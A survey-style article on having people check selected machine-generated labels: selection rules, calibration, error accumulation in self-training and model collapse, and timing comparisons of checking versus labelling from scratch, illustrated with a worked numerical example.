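# Human verification of selected machine-generated labels

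## Background: machine labels, human checks and the choice of what to check

Human verification of selected machine labels is a way of building datasets in which a model labels every item and people check only some of the labels. A label is the answer that goes with an item, such as "dog" for a photograph, "hostile" for a comment, or a rectangle around a person in a video frame. Engineers need labeled items both to train a model and to test it.

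For a long time people supplied nearly all labels by hand, which was slow. Sager, Janiesch and Zschech (2021), in *A survey of image labelling for computer vision applications*, give an estimate of 19 years for one person to label ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. Language models have since made labelling cheaper. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid crowd workers $416 to judge whether 5,000 German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, about 8.3 cents a comment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each, and classifiers trained on this larger set of labels did better than those trained on the crowd's.

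A machine label is a label that a model has assigned and no person has yet looked at. Some machine labels are wrong, and Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* that nothing guarantees how well a model will do on a particular dataset. For example, GPT-4 generated MALLS, a collection of about 28,000 English sentences with translations into formal logic. Its makers described 1,000 of the pairs as human-checked and set them aside for testing. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, reviewed the first 100 of these and found 42 wrong translations. After they corrected the set, three language models scored 16 to 20 percentage points higher on it. Wrong labels in training data cause a different kind of harm, especially in self-training, where a model learns from labels that it or an earlier version of it produced.

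### The labelling loop

The usual remedy is a loop that begins with a model labeling every item. A selection rule, which can be any procedure, then picks some of these labels for a person to check. This person, the checker, accepts or rejects each selected label. The project updates its labels, and may then retrain the model on them and repeat the loop.

In *OpenVeil*, Yang and Hostens (2026) describe a design of this sort for images. They wanted to publish 1,173 videos from calf barns, totaling 50.8 million frames, with every person masked. One model proposes boxes around possible people and is set to propose too many rather than too few. A second model, called a verifier model, scores how likely each box is to contain a person and discards the unlikely ones. A human checker then reviews some random frames and queues of frames where mistakes are likely or serious, such as those with a very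 large mask or a box that scored just below the verifier model's threshold. The logged review took one author about 2.4 hours. Reviewing every frame at 0.6 seconds each would have taken more than 8,000 hours.

A checker at that screen does three different things. The first is verification, in which a person sees an item with its machine label and says whether the label is right. If the boxes on a frame are right, the checker presses one key to accept them and open the next frame. The second is correction, which means replacing a wrong machine label with the right one. The checker deletes a box drawn on a calf, for example, or moves a box that is in the wrong place. The third is labelling from scratch, with no machine label to look at. The checker does this when the models have missed a person who is plainly there, and draws the box by hand. These tasks take quite different amounts of effort.

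The same distinction applies to text. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed US regulations, uses a model to sort public comments, and one of its authors checked a sample. The annotator saw the model's input and label, and answered whether the label was right and, if not, which label was. The model gave one comment about vaccines the topic "other". Rejecting "other" is verification, and replacing it with "health" is correction. Labelling from scratch would have meant reading the comment with the topic field empty and choosing a topic.

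The annotator accepted the model's label on 97 of the 102 items they could decide. This 95% agreement rate may overstate the model's accuracy, because the annotator could see the model's answer and people tend to go along with a suggested answer. A checker can miss an error by accepting a wrong label or raise a false alarm by rejecting a right one, and the wording of the question may affect how often each happens. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, reviewers see the model's suggestion but can't simply approve it and must pick a label from the full list. This rule is meant to stop them from deferring to the model.

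### Confidence and calibration

In a small project, people can check every machine-generated label. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a literature review, the reviewers went over the machine's proposed tags for all 257 papers. A larger project has to choose which labels to check, and most choose by the model's confidence, the probability it gives that its own label is right. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, calls this the dominant way of dividing labelling work between language models and people. In Yi's own method, two unrelated models instead label the same field, and a person sees the fields on which they disagree.

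Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as a condition on every confidence level p:

P(label is right | confidence = p) = p

An earlier study found that the neural networks of its time were poorly calibrated, and that the average confidence of a large image classifier was substantially higher than its accuracy. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), the calibration of language models varies with the model, the task, the prompt and how one asks for the probability.

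A selection rule can work even when a model's confidence is poorly calibrated. A rule that sends the 2,000 least confident labels to a checker uses only their order, so it selects the same items if the model overstates every confidence by the same amount. Poor calibration becomes a problem when a project relies on the number itself, for example by keeping every label above 0.9 without a check. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a task about empathy in which 78% of the items had a confidence of at least 0.9. Accuracy on those items was 0.383, against 0.371 for the whole task, so even the order was almost no use for choosing what to check. On most of the other tasks, the confident labels were more accurate than the rest, so confidence could still guide the choice.

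### What the checks are for

Active learning is an older way of allocating limited human attention and is easily confused with selective verification. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, describe it as a loop of training a model on the labels so far, picking unlabelled items and having a person label them, which repeats until the budget runs out. Researchers usually assume that each item has one true label, that the person always labels correctly and that every label costs the same. The selection rule tends to pick the items that are hardest for the current model, because their labels improve it most. In selective verification, the items already have labels, and the person checks whether they are right.

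The two approaches can pick very different items. A blurred animal that might be a cat or a dog is a good candidate for active learning, but its machine label may well be right, and experts may disagree about it. A sharp photograph of a dog labelled "cat" would add little to what a model learns about dogs, but a checker can fix the error at a glance. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this difference by ranking clear mistakes first, ambiguous items later because they may need several opinions, and labels that look right last. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) combines elements of both approaches in a rule for deciding when to label a new item and when to get another opinion on an old one.

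Which labels to check depends on the project's goal. One possible goal is an accurate dataset. This is the goal of Candès and his co-authors, who describe it as "neither fitting a predictive model nor statistical inference". Every wrong label then counts equally, so the checks should go to the labels most likely to be wrong. Accurate labels matter most in test sets. In an experiment by Bernhardt and colleagues, one image classifier scored 46.5% and a second scored 45.9% when 40% of the labels were wrong. On clean labels, the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%, so anyone who relied on the faulty labels would have chosen the worse model.

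If the aim is to train a better model, errors no longer count equally. One wrong label among thousands of near-identical correct ones may not affect the model, while a few in a rare class can make it learn the wrong boundary. The rule for choosing what to check therefore has to weigh how much the model would learn from an item as well as how likely its label is to be wrong. *Beyond Active Learning* (Beck, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2023) sorts items into three tiers. People see the hard items picked by active learning and the items of middling difficulty, both with a suggested label, and the machine labels on the easiest items are accepted unchecked.

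Sometimes the goal is only to estimate some quantity. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a government that wants to know the share of households below the poverty line. A model makes a prediction for every household, and surveyors visit a few. Many wrong predictions can go uncorrected without distorting the estimate, provided that errors in one direction cancel those in the other. But if the surveyors mainly visit households with uncertain predictions, the poverty rate among those households is not the national rate.

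Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, deal with this by giving each item a known probability of a check and dividing by it:

estimate = average over all items of [machine label + (checked label − machine label) / probability of a check]

The second term is zero for an item that nobody checked. If an item had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, an error found on it counts ten times, to represent itself and nine similar errors that were not checked. Every item must have some chance of being checked, or its errors will not be represented, so Wu and colleagues mix some uniform sampling into their rule. Checking only the 2,000 least confident labels is a sensible way to clean a dataset, but it breaks this condition. The weighting can also make estimates noisy, because an item that the model labels confidently but wrongly has a tiny chance of being checked, and its error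 gets an enormous weight if found. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns of overly noisy estimates when the uncertainty scores are poor.

### A running example

Suppose a model produces 10,000 labels, 1,000 of them wrong, and a human checker can review 2,000 of them. The rule for selecting labels to review has an error recall of 60%, meaning it sends the checker 60% of all the wrong labels. The checker therefore sees 600 wrong labels and 1,400 right ones. If the checker catches 80% of these wrong labels and rejects 5% of the right ones, checking removes 480 errors and adds 70, leaving 590 wrong labels. The remaining error, the share of all labels that are wrong after checking, is 5.9%.

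In general, let N be the number of labels, E the number of wrong ones, K the number of checks, r the error recall, c the share of the wrong labels shown that the checker catches, and f the share of the right labels shown that the checker rejects. Then

remaining error = [E − c·r·E + f·(K − r·E)] / N

Random selection has an error recall of K/N, here 20%. The formula holds only if the checker replaces every rejected wrong label with the right one. This is automatic when there are two possible labels, but a checker who has to choose from a long list of topics or redraw a box may get the replacement wrong.

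| Checks | Wrong labels shown | Right labels shown | Fixed | Spoiled | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 (10.0%) |
| 2,000 at random | 200 | 1,800 | 160 | 90 | 930 (9.3%) |
| 2,000, error recall 60% | 600 | 1,400 | 480 | 70 | 590 (5.9%) |
| The same 2,000, checker never errs | 600 | 1,400 | 600 | 0 | 400 (4.0%) |
| All 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 800 | 450 | 650 (6.5%) |

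In the last row, checking every label takes five times as many checks as checking the selected 2,000 and leaves more errors. Checking a batch reduces errors only if the share of wrong labels in it is above f/(c + f), which is one in 17 for this checker. Among the 8,000 labels that the rule passes over, 400 are wrong, or one in 20, so the checker would spoil slightly more of them than they would fix. This assumes that the checker's two rates stay the same whatever the mix of items, which may not be true of real people.

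The example also shows selection bias. Of the 2,000 selected labels, 30% are wrong, and using that figure as the model's overall error rate would be off by a factor of three. Checking randomly chosen frames, like those in the barn videos, guards against this mistake.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers measure error recall, the share of wrong labels that a rule finds, on datasets with gold labels, which they treat as correct when they count errors. Gold labels usually come from experts or from agreement among several people, and they can be wrong too. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) asked an education researcher to compare human and machine codings of teachers' messages without knowing which was which. The models looked clearly worse than people on the usual measure, agreement with human coders, but the researcher preferred the human codings 51.5% of the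 time and the machine codings 48.5%.

Experiments with annotators measure how many wrong labels people catch and how many correct ones they reject. Timing studies measure how long a check takes and can leave out accuracy. For example, before calculating the times, Beck and colleagues discarded every image that a volunteer had labelled wrongly.

Other tests replace the person with a simulated annotator, a stored gold label that the program reveals on request. Researchers can then run a whole loop many times at almost no cost, as Hakimi and colleagues did, but such an annotator normally never makes mistakes. Bernhardt's group made the simulation more realistic by drawing each new label from the distribution of labels that real people had given the same image. Theoretical work provides guarantees on the remaining error, under assumptions that readers can inspect. Candès and colleagues, for example,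 define the expert's label as the truth in their guarantee.

Records of large projects show how real checkers work at full scale, but often there are no independent gold labels to judge the checkers against. For example, Yang and Hostens report that their system covered all 172 people in 731 test frames. However, the test boxes came from people checking the system's own proposals, so the count leaves out anyone missed by both the system and the checkers.

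When these kinds of evidence disagree, it is usually because they treat the checker differently. Theoretical and simulation studies mostly assume a perfect checker (c = 1 and f = 0). In the example, this assumption alone lowers the remaining error from 5.9% to 4.0%.

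## How labelling errors spread: models and training experiments

In the running example, 590 of the 10,000 labels are still wrong after checking. If the project only publishes the dataset, the count stays at 590. If it uses the labels for self-training, the next model can repeat these mistakes and make similar ones on items that the first model labelled correctly.

### From wrong label to training target

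Suppose a model labels a photograph of a small dog "cat" with a confidence of 0.6, and the project adds the photograph to its training set under that label. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which for one item is usually

loss = −log(probability that the model gives to the item's label)

The loss on this photograph is 0.51 when the probability of "cat" is 0.6, and 0.05 when it is 0.95. Training therefore raises the probability of "cat", just as it would for a photograph of a real cat, because the formula does not depend on whether the label is true. The retrained model labels the dog "cat" again, now with a confidence of, say, 0.95, and may also start to mislabel other small dogs.

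If the project sends every label with a confidence below 0.9 to a checker, the checker would see this photograph in the first round but not in the second. The confidence is higher in the second round only because the model has trained on its own answer.

Many self-training methods apply a confidence threshold from the start. *Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) describes a version in which a machine label counts towards the loss only if the model's highest class probability exceeds a set value. This can exclude a dog labelled "cat" with a probability of 0.6 but still admit one labelled "cat" at 0.97. Training on the admitted error makes the model more confident that similar dogs are cats, and some of them then cross the threshold too.

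In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) use the term "confirmation bias" for a network's overfitting to its own wrong predictions. In this literature, a pseudo-label is a machine label used as a training target. According to Qin, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *FlexSSL*, errors accumulate more when some of the human labels are also wrong, because the first model then makes more mistakes.

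Errors can also spread without retraining. A mask that slips off a person in one video frame may stay off in later frames, because the program starts each frame from the last. A program that copies labels between similar items in a graph can copy errors too. Wen and colleagues used a similar method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They grouped the photographs by similarity and copied ten human labels to the other members of each group. About 71% of the copied labels were right, although all ten human labels were correct. Such errors stay within the video or the group, and a project can fix the source and run the copying again. An error learned in training is stored in the model's weights, so it can affect any item the model labels later, and correcting the original label changes nothing until someone retrains the model.

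### A simple recurrence

A recurrence can illustrate how errors build up over several rounds of self-training. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

next error = e0 + k(1 − c) × current error

Here e0 is the error of a model trained on correct labels, k is the share of wrong labels that the new model repeats, and c is the share of wrong labels that people catch and correct before retraining. The share c is out of all wrong labels, including those that no checker saw. In the running example, the selection rule finds 60% of the wrong labels and the checker catches 80% of those, so c = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

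Take e0 = 5% and k = 0.8, and start with an error of 5%.

| Rounds of retraining | Error without checks | Error with c = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 18.4% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 22.9% | 8.6% |
| Limit | 25.0% | 8.6% |

The error approaches a limit of e0 / [1 − k(1 − c)], the value that another round leaves unchanged. The checks catch fewer than half of the wrong labels in any round, but they cut the final error by about two-thirds because a mistake that survives one round is checked again in the next.

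The recurrence assumes that e0, k and c stay constant, that the model relabels everything in each round, and that repeated errors and new ones fall on different items. It also assumes that checkers never change a correct label to a wrong one. If they do this to 0.7% of all labels in each round, as in the running example, and the model repeats these errors at the same rate, the limit rises from 8.6% to 9.5%.

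It fails in several situations. Correct machine labels also improve the model, so e0 and k may fall as the training set grows, and the error can then shrink without any checks. But one wrong label may cause several new errors, which makes k larger than 1. If k(1 − c) reaches 1, the error can spread to the whole dataset. For a project that selects labels by confidence, the most doubtful assumption is that c stays constant. As the model's confidence in its mistakes rises, the rule sends fewer of them to the checker. If c fell from 0.48 to 0.2, the limit would be 13.9%.

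### Experiments with image classifiers

Arazo and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They kept the human labels on a few of the training photographs and let the network label the rest, updating its labels after every pass through the data. The plain version of this method had a final error on held-out photographs of 11.4% with 4,000 human labels and 52.4% with 500.

Training on the human labels alone gave error rates of 19.3% with 4,000 labels and 43.6% with 500, so self-training helped in the first case and seems to have hurt in the second. The comparison is loose because the two sets of runs used different held-out photographs and altered the training images in different ways. The group also found that the network's confidence in its wrong answers rose sharply during training, which is direct evidence for the step in which the model repeats its mistake with more confidence.

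Later methods need far fewer human labels, but their accuracy also falls sharply when they have too few. Wen and colleagues tested FlexMatch, which trains only on confident machine labels. With 40 human labels for all of CIFAR-10, it reached 94.9% accuracy, close to the 95.4% from training on every human label. With ten labels, one per class on average, it reached 59.1%.

They looked for the cause in a toy problem, in which a small network has to tell apart two interlocking crescents of points. The machine labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 human labels per crescent, and much less accurate with 2. Training ran for 200 iterations, but after the first 25 it corrected few of the remaining mistakes. The researchers then mixed in better labels, obtained by clustering the points, for five passes through the data, either at the start of training or a quarter, half or three-quarters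 of the way through. Averaged over 20 runs, the better labels helped most when added at the start. The experiment involved no human checking, but it suggests that a project limited to a fixed number of checks should do many of them before the first retraining.

The choice of photographs for people to label also made a large difference on CIFAR-10. With ten labels on randomly chosen photographs, accuracy averaged 58% and varied widely between runs. Labelling photographs from the middle of groups of similar ones raised the average to 77%, and adding the copied labels early in training raised it to 83%. Keeping the copied labels throughout training limited the model's accuracy, so the method drops them partway through.

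### Language models that vote on their own answers

A language model can label its own training data by voting. It writes several answers to each maths problem, and the most common answer becomes the label. Reinforcement learning then rewards every answer that matches the label, which makes such answers more likely. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues that this should improve the model because a majority answer tends to be more accurate than a single one.

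If 10 of a model's 16 answers to a problem are "42" and the right answer is 41, however, majority voting rewards "42". *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports measurements consistent with this. When the language model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the share of answers that agreed with the majority rose much faster with training on its own votes than with training on the true answers.

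The gains often don't last. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model but one eventually failed under prolonged training on its own votes or confidence. The exception, a model specialised in mathematics, stayed stable on maths problems when it trained on votes, but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several safeguards, such as ignoring uncertain majorities or intervening when right answers start to disappear from the votes. These reduce confirmation bias, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

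### How good the checking has to be

A separate line of theory deals with model collapse, the decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models. Researchers study whether a person or a model can prevent this by filtering out bad examples.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a problem with two classes and unlimited machine-labelled data. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the filter keeps a right label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The retrained model becomes perfectly accurate if

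p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above that value. Rearranged, the condition is pψ < (1 − p)φ, which means that right labels must outnumber wrong ones among those the filter keeps. With no filter the limit is 50% wrong labels. The checks in the running example keep 99% of the right labels and 52% of the wrong ones, and a filter with those rates would raise the limit to 66%.

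This condition is very easy to meet. The running example starts with 10% of its labels wrong, so by this theorem it would need no checks, given unlimited data. A filter matters more when most of the labels are wrong, as they were in one experiment by Feng and colleagues. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. They then used its answers to train new copies from scratch. Without a filter, a copy trained on ten million of these answers did worse than the original, which had learned from 200,000 correct examples. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. The copies overtook the original when the limit in the formula was about 0.65, which corresponds to a filter that discards roughly 46% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. They report that 0.65 is close to the original's error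 rate, which is where the theorem puts the turning point.

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports a similar dependence for models that learn from computer programs they wrote themselves. When the filter was changed and the training method kept the same, the variable that mattered was the filter's precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct.

The eigenvalue filters made their mistakes at random, which is the less harmful kind. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Random mistakes in the checks mostly slowed learning, while wrong acceptances that the model could learn to trigger sometimes made training collapse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that, when mistakes are random, the model improves only if the check accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts both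 equally often, the model drifts, and if it accepts wrong answers more often, the model gets worse. If the same distinction holds for people, a checker who misses one wrong label in five through inattention does less harm than one who always accepts the same kind of mistake.

A filter's usefulness depends on whether it can recognise the mistakes of the particular model whose output it filters, and a better model is not automatically better at this. Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 write news summaries and used a selection of them for further training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selection was about as useful as a random one. Llama-2's own selection worked better.

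Verification needs to be more accurate when a model is retrained over many rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model that repeatedly generates data, filters it and retrains on what is left. The filter has its own estimate of the truth and accepts any data point close enough to it. At first, filtering removes noise and the model improves. But every round also moves the model towards the filter's estimate, and with enough data the model converges on that estimate. A slightly biased filter therefore gives early gains that level off or reverse, and only an unbiased one lets the model converge on the truth.

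Their experiments with images of handwritten digits follow this pattern. When a strong filter kept the most realistic tenth of its output, an image generator trained on only 500 real images improved quickly and then levelled off. Weaker filters led to an earlier plateau or a decline.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) is the work closest to the recurrence. It measures the share of wrong answers that a verifier model accepts, which equals 1 − c if the verifier sees every answer and its rejections lead to correct replacements. The researchers gave school maths problems to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers without seeing the solutions. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. A stronger model makes subtler mistakes, so c can fall as training improves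 the model.

In the recurrence, every wrong label has the same chance of being caught in each round, but Rajput and colleagues argue that an error the verifier model cannot detect gets past it every time and is never corrected. If the initial error rate is q and the verifier model accepts a share b of the wrong answers, the error rate should settle above zero, at or below about q × b. In their simulation, q × b was 33%. The error rate settled at 25% in a loop that trained only on corrected answers and at 30% in one that also trained on accepted answers.

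They could not test this limit on real language models because retraining on the corrections made the models worse. In one of these runs, the true error of the answers varied between 14% and 32%, while the verifier model's estimate stayed near 3%. A project can therefore miss a serious decline if it measures progress with the same filter it uses to select training data.

### What self-training can do without human checks

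Much of the evidence on image classifiers is more encouraging. Arazo and colleagues reduced the error with 500 human labels from 52.4% to 13.7% by changing only the training method. One change was mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, making it less confident in any single label. The other put at least 16 human-labelled photographs in every batch of 100, instead of about one. With further random alterations to the images and the network, the error on the test set was 8.8%. These methods were less dependable with 250 labels. One type of network had an error of 9.4%, but two others had errors of about 24%.

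Qin and colleagues train a second model to guess whether each label came from a person or a machine, and use its output to decide how much weight the label gets in training. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that lets the labels change during training. A teacher network labels images for a student network. After each step, the method adjusts the teacher based on the student's performance on human-labelled images, so labels that harm the student become less likely. With 4,000 human labels on CIFAR-10, the student reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for the same type of network trained on all 50,000 human labels. On ImageNet, with human labels for a tenth of the images, the student reached 73.9%, compared with 76.9% for training with human labels for all the images.

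So self-training can work very well without anyone checking a machine label, but all of these methods rely on a core of correct human labels. Pham and colleagues use theirs to steer the teacher throughout training. The benchmarks also favour self-training, because the unlabelled images come from the same collection as the labelled ones. Qin and colleagues note that most self-training methods assume the two kinds of data are alike. The teacher cannot learn to correct a mistake that never shows up in the labelled core.

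Human checks are most likely to help when there are few correct initial labels, when the new items differ from the labelled ones, or when the model makes consistent, confident errors. Correcting labels can help even when verification is perfect, because filtering can only keep right answers the model has already produced, and for some items the model produces none.

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory based on this gap. The theory requires an exact test of whether the model's answers are right, and an outside source that answers the items the model fails. The source can be poor, as long as some fixed share of its answers is right in every round. By the paper's formula, getting the error down to 5% takes at most 58 rounds if a tenth of the outside answers are right, and at most 13 if half are.

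One experiment used school maths problems to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that began with an accuracy of 21.9%. After five rounds of training on its own answers, it scored 15.3% when all the answers were used and 37.1% when only the correct ones were kept. Adding outside answers for problems it had failed raised the score to 44.6%, compared with 42.0% when the outside answers were for random problems. On a smaller set of programming tasks, these additions made little difference to test scores. The outside answers came from another copy of Gemma rather than a person, so the experiment does not show how much human corrections would help.

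The choice of which labels to check also matters. Rajput and colleagues added perfect audits of randomly chosen items to their simulation. Even auditing 40% of all items lowered the final error only from 25% to 22%. Most of the audits fell on items that the verifier model had already judged correctly.

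## Timing studies: what a check costs compared with labelling from scratch

A program supplied the audit answers in that simulation, so the audits took no human time. Real checks do, and they only make sense in bulk if checking an item is much quicker than labelling it from scratch. The time saved depends on how often the machine is right and on what the project does with rejected labels.

### Two designs and two formulas

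In a two-step design the checker only answers yes or no, and every rejected item goes to a person who labels it from scratch. Let tV be the time to verify an item, tA the time to label it from scratch, and p the share of machine labels that the checker accepts. Every item takes tV, and the rejected share takes a further tA, so

cost per item = tV + (1 − p)tA

Labelling everything from scratch costs tA per item. The two-step design is cheaper if tV + (1 − p)tA is less than tA, which simplifies to

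p > tV/tA

*It is better to Verify* (Weber, Piovano and Bradford, 2021) reports that, for a voice assistant, checking a label (tV) took 0.4 times as long as labelling from scratch (tA), and checkers accepted 97% of the labels. Checking every label and redoing the rejected 3% therefore took 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.43, or 43%, of the time needed for full labelling. Checking would have saved time at any acceptance rate above 40%. Even with a perfect model, it would have taken 40% of the time, because someone still has to look at every item.

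In a one-step design the checker accepts the label or fixes it on the spot. Beck and colleagues use cv for the time to accept a right suggestion and ca for the time to replace a wrong one:

cost per item = p·cv + (1 − p)ca

p is now the share of suggestions that are right, which equals the share accepted if the checker never errs. With cv = 1 and ca = 3, the average time per label is 0.97 + 0.09 = 1.06 units when p is 0.97, and 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 units when p is 0.5. The table compares the two designs, assuming that a check takes 1 unit of time in both, and that fixing a label and labelling from scratch both take 3.

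| Share accepted | Two-step | One-step | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.09 | 1.06 | 3 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.00 | 3 |
| One in three | 3.00 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 10% | 3.70 | 2.80 | 3 |

The two formulas give almost the same result when the machine is nearly always right, but they differ when it is often wrong. A rejected label takes tV + tA in the two-step design, because one person checks it and another starts again. In the one-step design it takes ca. If ca is no larger than tA, as in the table, using suggestions never takes longer than labelling from scratch, however bad the model is. If the checker has to study the suggestion, reject it and then do the whole job anyway, ca equals tV + tA and the two formulas are the same. The difference therefore depends on whether correcting a wrong suggestion is faster than rejecting it and starting again. It probably is for a box that is slightly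 too wide, but it may not be for a wrong topic from a long list, and a badly wrong outline can take longer to repair than to draw.

Zhang, Tennekes and colleagues (2021), in *Using Simulation to Aid the Design and Optimization of Intelligent User Interfaces*, drew on projects such as checking a model that finds solar panels in aerial images. They separate the time spent viewing every item from the time spent correcting the wrong ones, and also count the time spent opening a batch, looking it over and using commands that change the whole batch. For example, a batch of 20 yes-or-no labels might contain eight wrong "no" labels, two wrong "yes" labels and ten correct "yes" labels. Fixing the ten errors one at a time takes ten commands, but setting every label to "yes" and then changing two takes three. With such commands, the correction time depends on how the errors cluster as well as on their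 number, and a batch in which every label is wrong takes a single command to fix. In their simulations of a skilled user, showing 20 items at a time was faster than showing 12, or 30 or more.

In all of these formulas, a missed error reduces the total time, because accepting a wrong label is quicker than fixing it. In the running example, the checker rejects 550 of the 2,000 selected labels (480 wrong and 70 right), so p is 72.5%. If tV is 0.4 times tA, the two-step process takes 67.5% as long as full labelling, which is the time needed to label 1,350 items from scratch. A checker who accepted everything would need only the time it takes to label 800 items, but would correct no errors.

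By the same arithmetic, a good selection rule reduces the time spent per corrected error. Among 2,000 randomly chosen labels, the checker rejects only 250, and the work takes as long as producing 1,050 labels from scratch. With the rule, the average check takes longer because more of the labels are wrong, but each corrected error takes the time of 2.8 labels instead of 6.6.

### When checking loses: the case of boxes

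Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation*, derived the same break-even point for boxes around objects in photographs. They took their times from earlier studies: 1.8 seconds to check a box, 25.5 seconds to draw one in an older interface and 7 seconds in a newer one. Checking saves time if the person accepts more than 7% of the proposed boxes with the older interface, or more than 26% with the newer one.

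A simulated annotator then worked with these fixed times. With a weak detector, a strict standard for an acceptable box and the faster interface, checking one box before drawing took 7.6 seconds on average, compared with 7.0 for drawing immediately. The two-step formula implies that the annotator accepted about 17% of the boxes, below the break-even point. With the slower interface, the same check cut the average from 25.5 to 23.0 seconds. With a strong detector and the faster interface, it cut the average from 7.0 to 3.5 seconds.

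After a rejection, the program can propose another box. The group proved that the quickest plan is to show boxes in descending order of their chance of acceptance, and to draw as soon as the next box's chance is no higher than tV/tA. The proof assumes that these chances are known and that rejecting one box doesn't change the others' chances. Checking every proposal before drawing was very slow with the weak detector, at 31.8 seconds per object. A rule using estimated chances took 6.8 seconds, which avoided the loss but gained little. When the researchers retrained the detector as boxes accumulated, the rule led to drawing almost every time at first and mostly to checks later.

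When people draw boxes faster, they must accept a larger share of the machine's boxes for checking to save time. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* reports an average of four seconds per box, plus a second to move between images, in its 2026 timings. If a check still takes 1.8 seconds, it saves time only when people accept more than 45% of the boxes. Repeated checks also add up. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), 11 answers about an object, each taking under two seconds, took 16.5 to 21.1 seconds altogether, as long as drawing four or five boxes at the four-second rate.

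### The 2023 experiment with volunteers

Beck and colleagues measured cv and ca directly. Volunteers saw one image at a time with a suggested label that had a 50% chance of being right. They clicked to the next image if they accepted the label, or first corrected it by choosing another from a drop-down menu or typing one in. Each volunteer labelled about 100 images from each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, STL-10 (similar to CIFAR-10), SVHN (house numbers) and UC Merced Land Use (aerial photographs). For most volunteers, fixing a wrong suggestion took three to four times as long as accepting a right one.

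The researchers discarded images that volunteers mislabelled, so the study provides no information about missed errors. If a volunteer had clicked through without looking, this rule would have removed about half of their images, and the rest would have given a very fast verification time. The rule also removes false alarms, which are probably slower than ordinary acceptances.

No one labelled images without a suggestion, so the experiment supports the ratio of ca to cv but does not measure how much time suggestions save. The paper instead assumes that fixing a wrong label is equivalent to labelling from scratch, and this assumption makes the one-step design impossible to beat. Half of the suggestions were also wrong, which gave the volunteers good reason to look at each one. People may check faster and less carefully when 97 of every 100 suggestions are right.

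The ratio of three or four need not hold for other tasks. Fixing a label can take a single click when there are only two classes, but when there are a thousand, most of the work is finding the right one. In *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2020) asked three people whether a model's labels were right on 100 photographs from a 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Half of the labels were wrong. The answers took 2.72 seconds on average, with a precision of 92.3%. For a full label, they cite an earlier estimate of about a minute, or 22 times as long. This ratio is rough because the two times come from different studies with different people. The precision figure shows that quick checks contain mistakes, but it does not separate missed errors from false alarms.

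### Timings for video, text and medical images

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), the most carefully designed of the newer comparisons, found a modest saving. In it, 18 annotators marked and labelled events in surveillance-style videos. Each annotator worked on five videos with a model's suggestions and five different ones without, with the order of the two conditions balanced across annotators. Suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23% (95% confidence interval 12% to 33%), though about 28% of the annotators were no faster with them.

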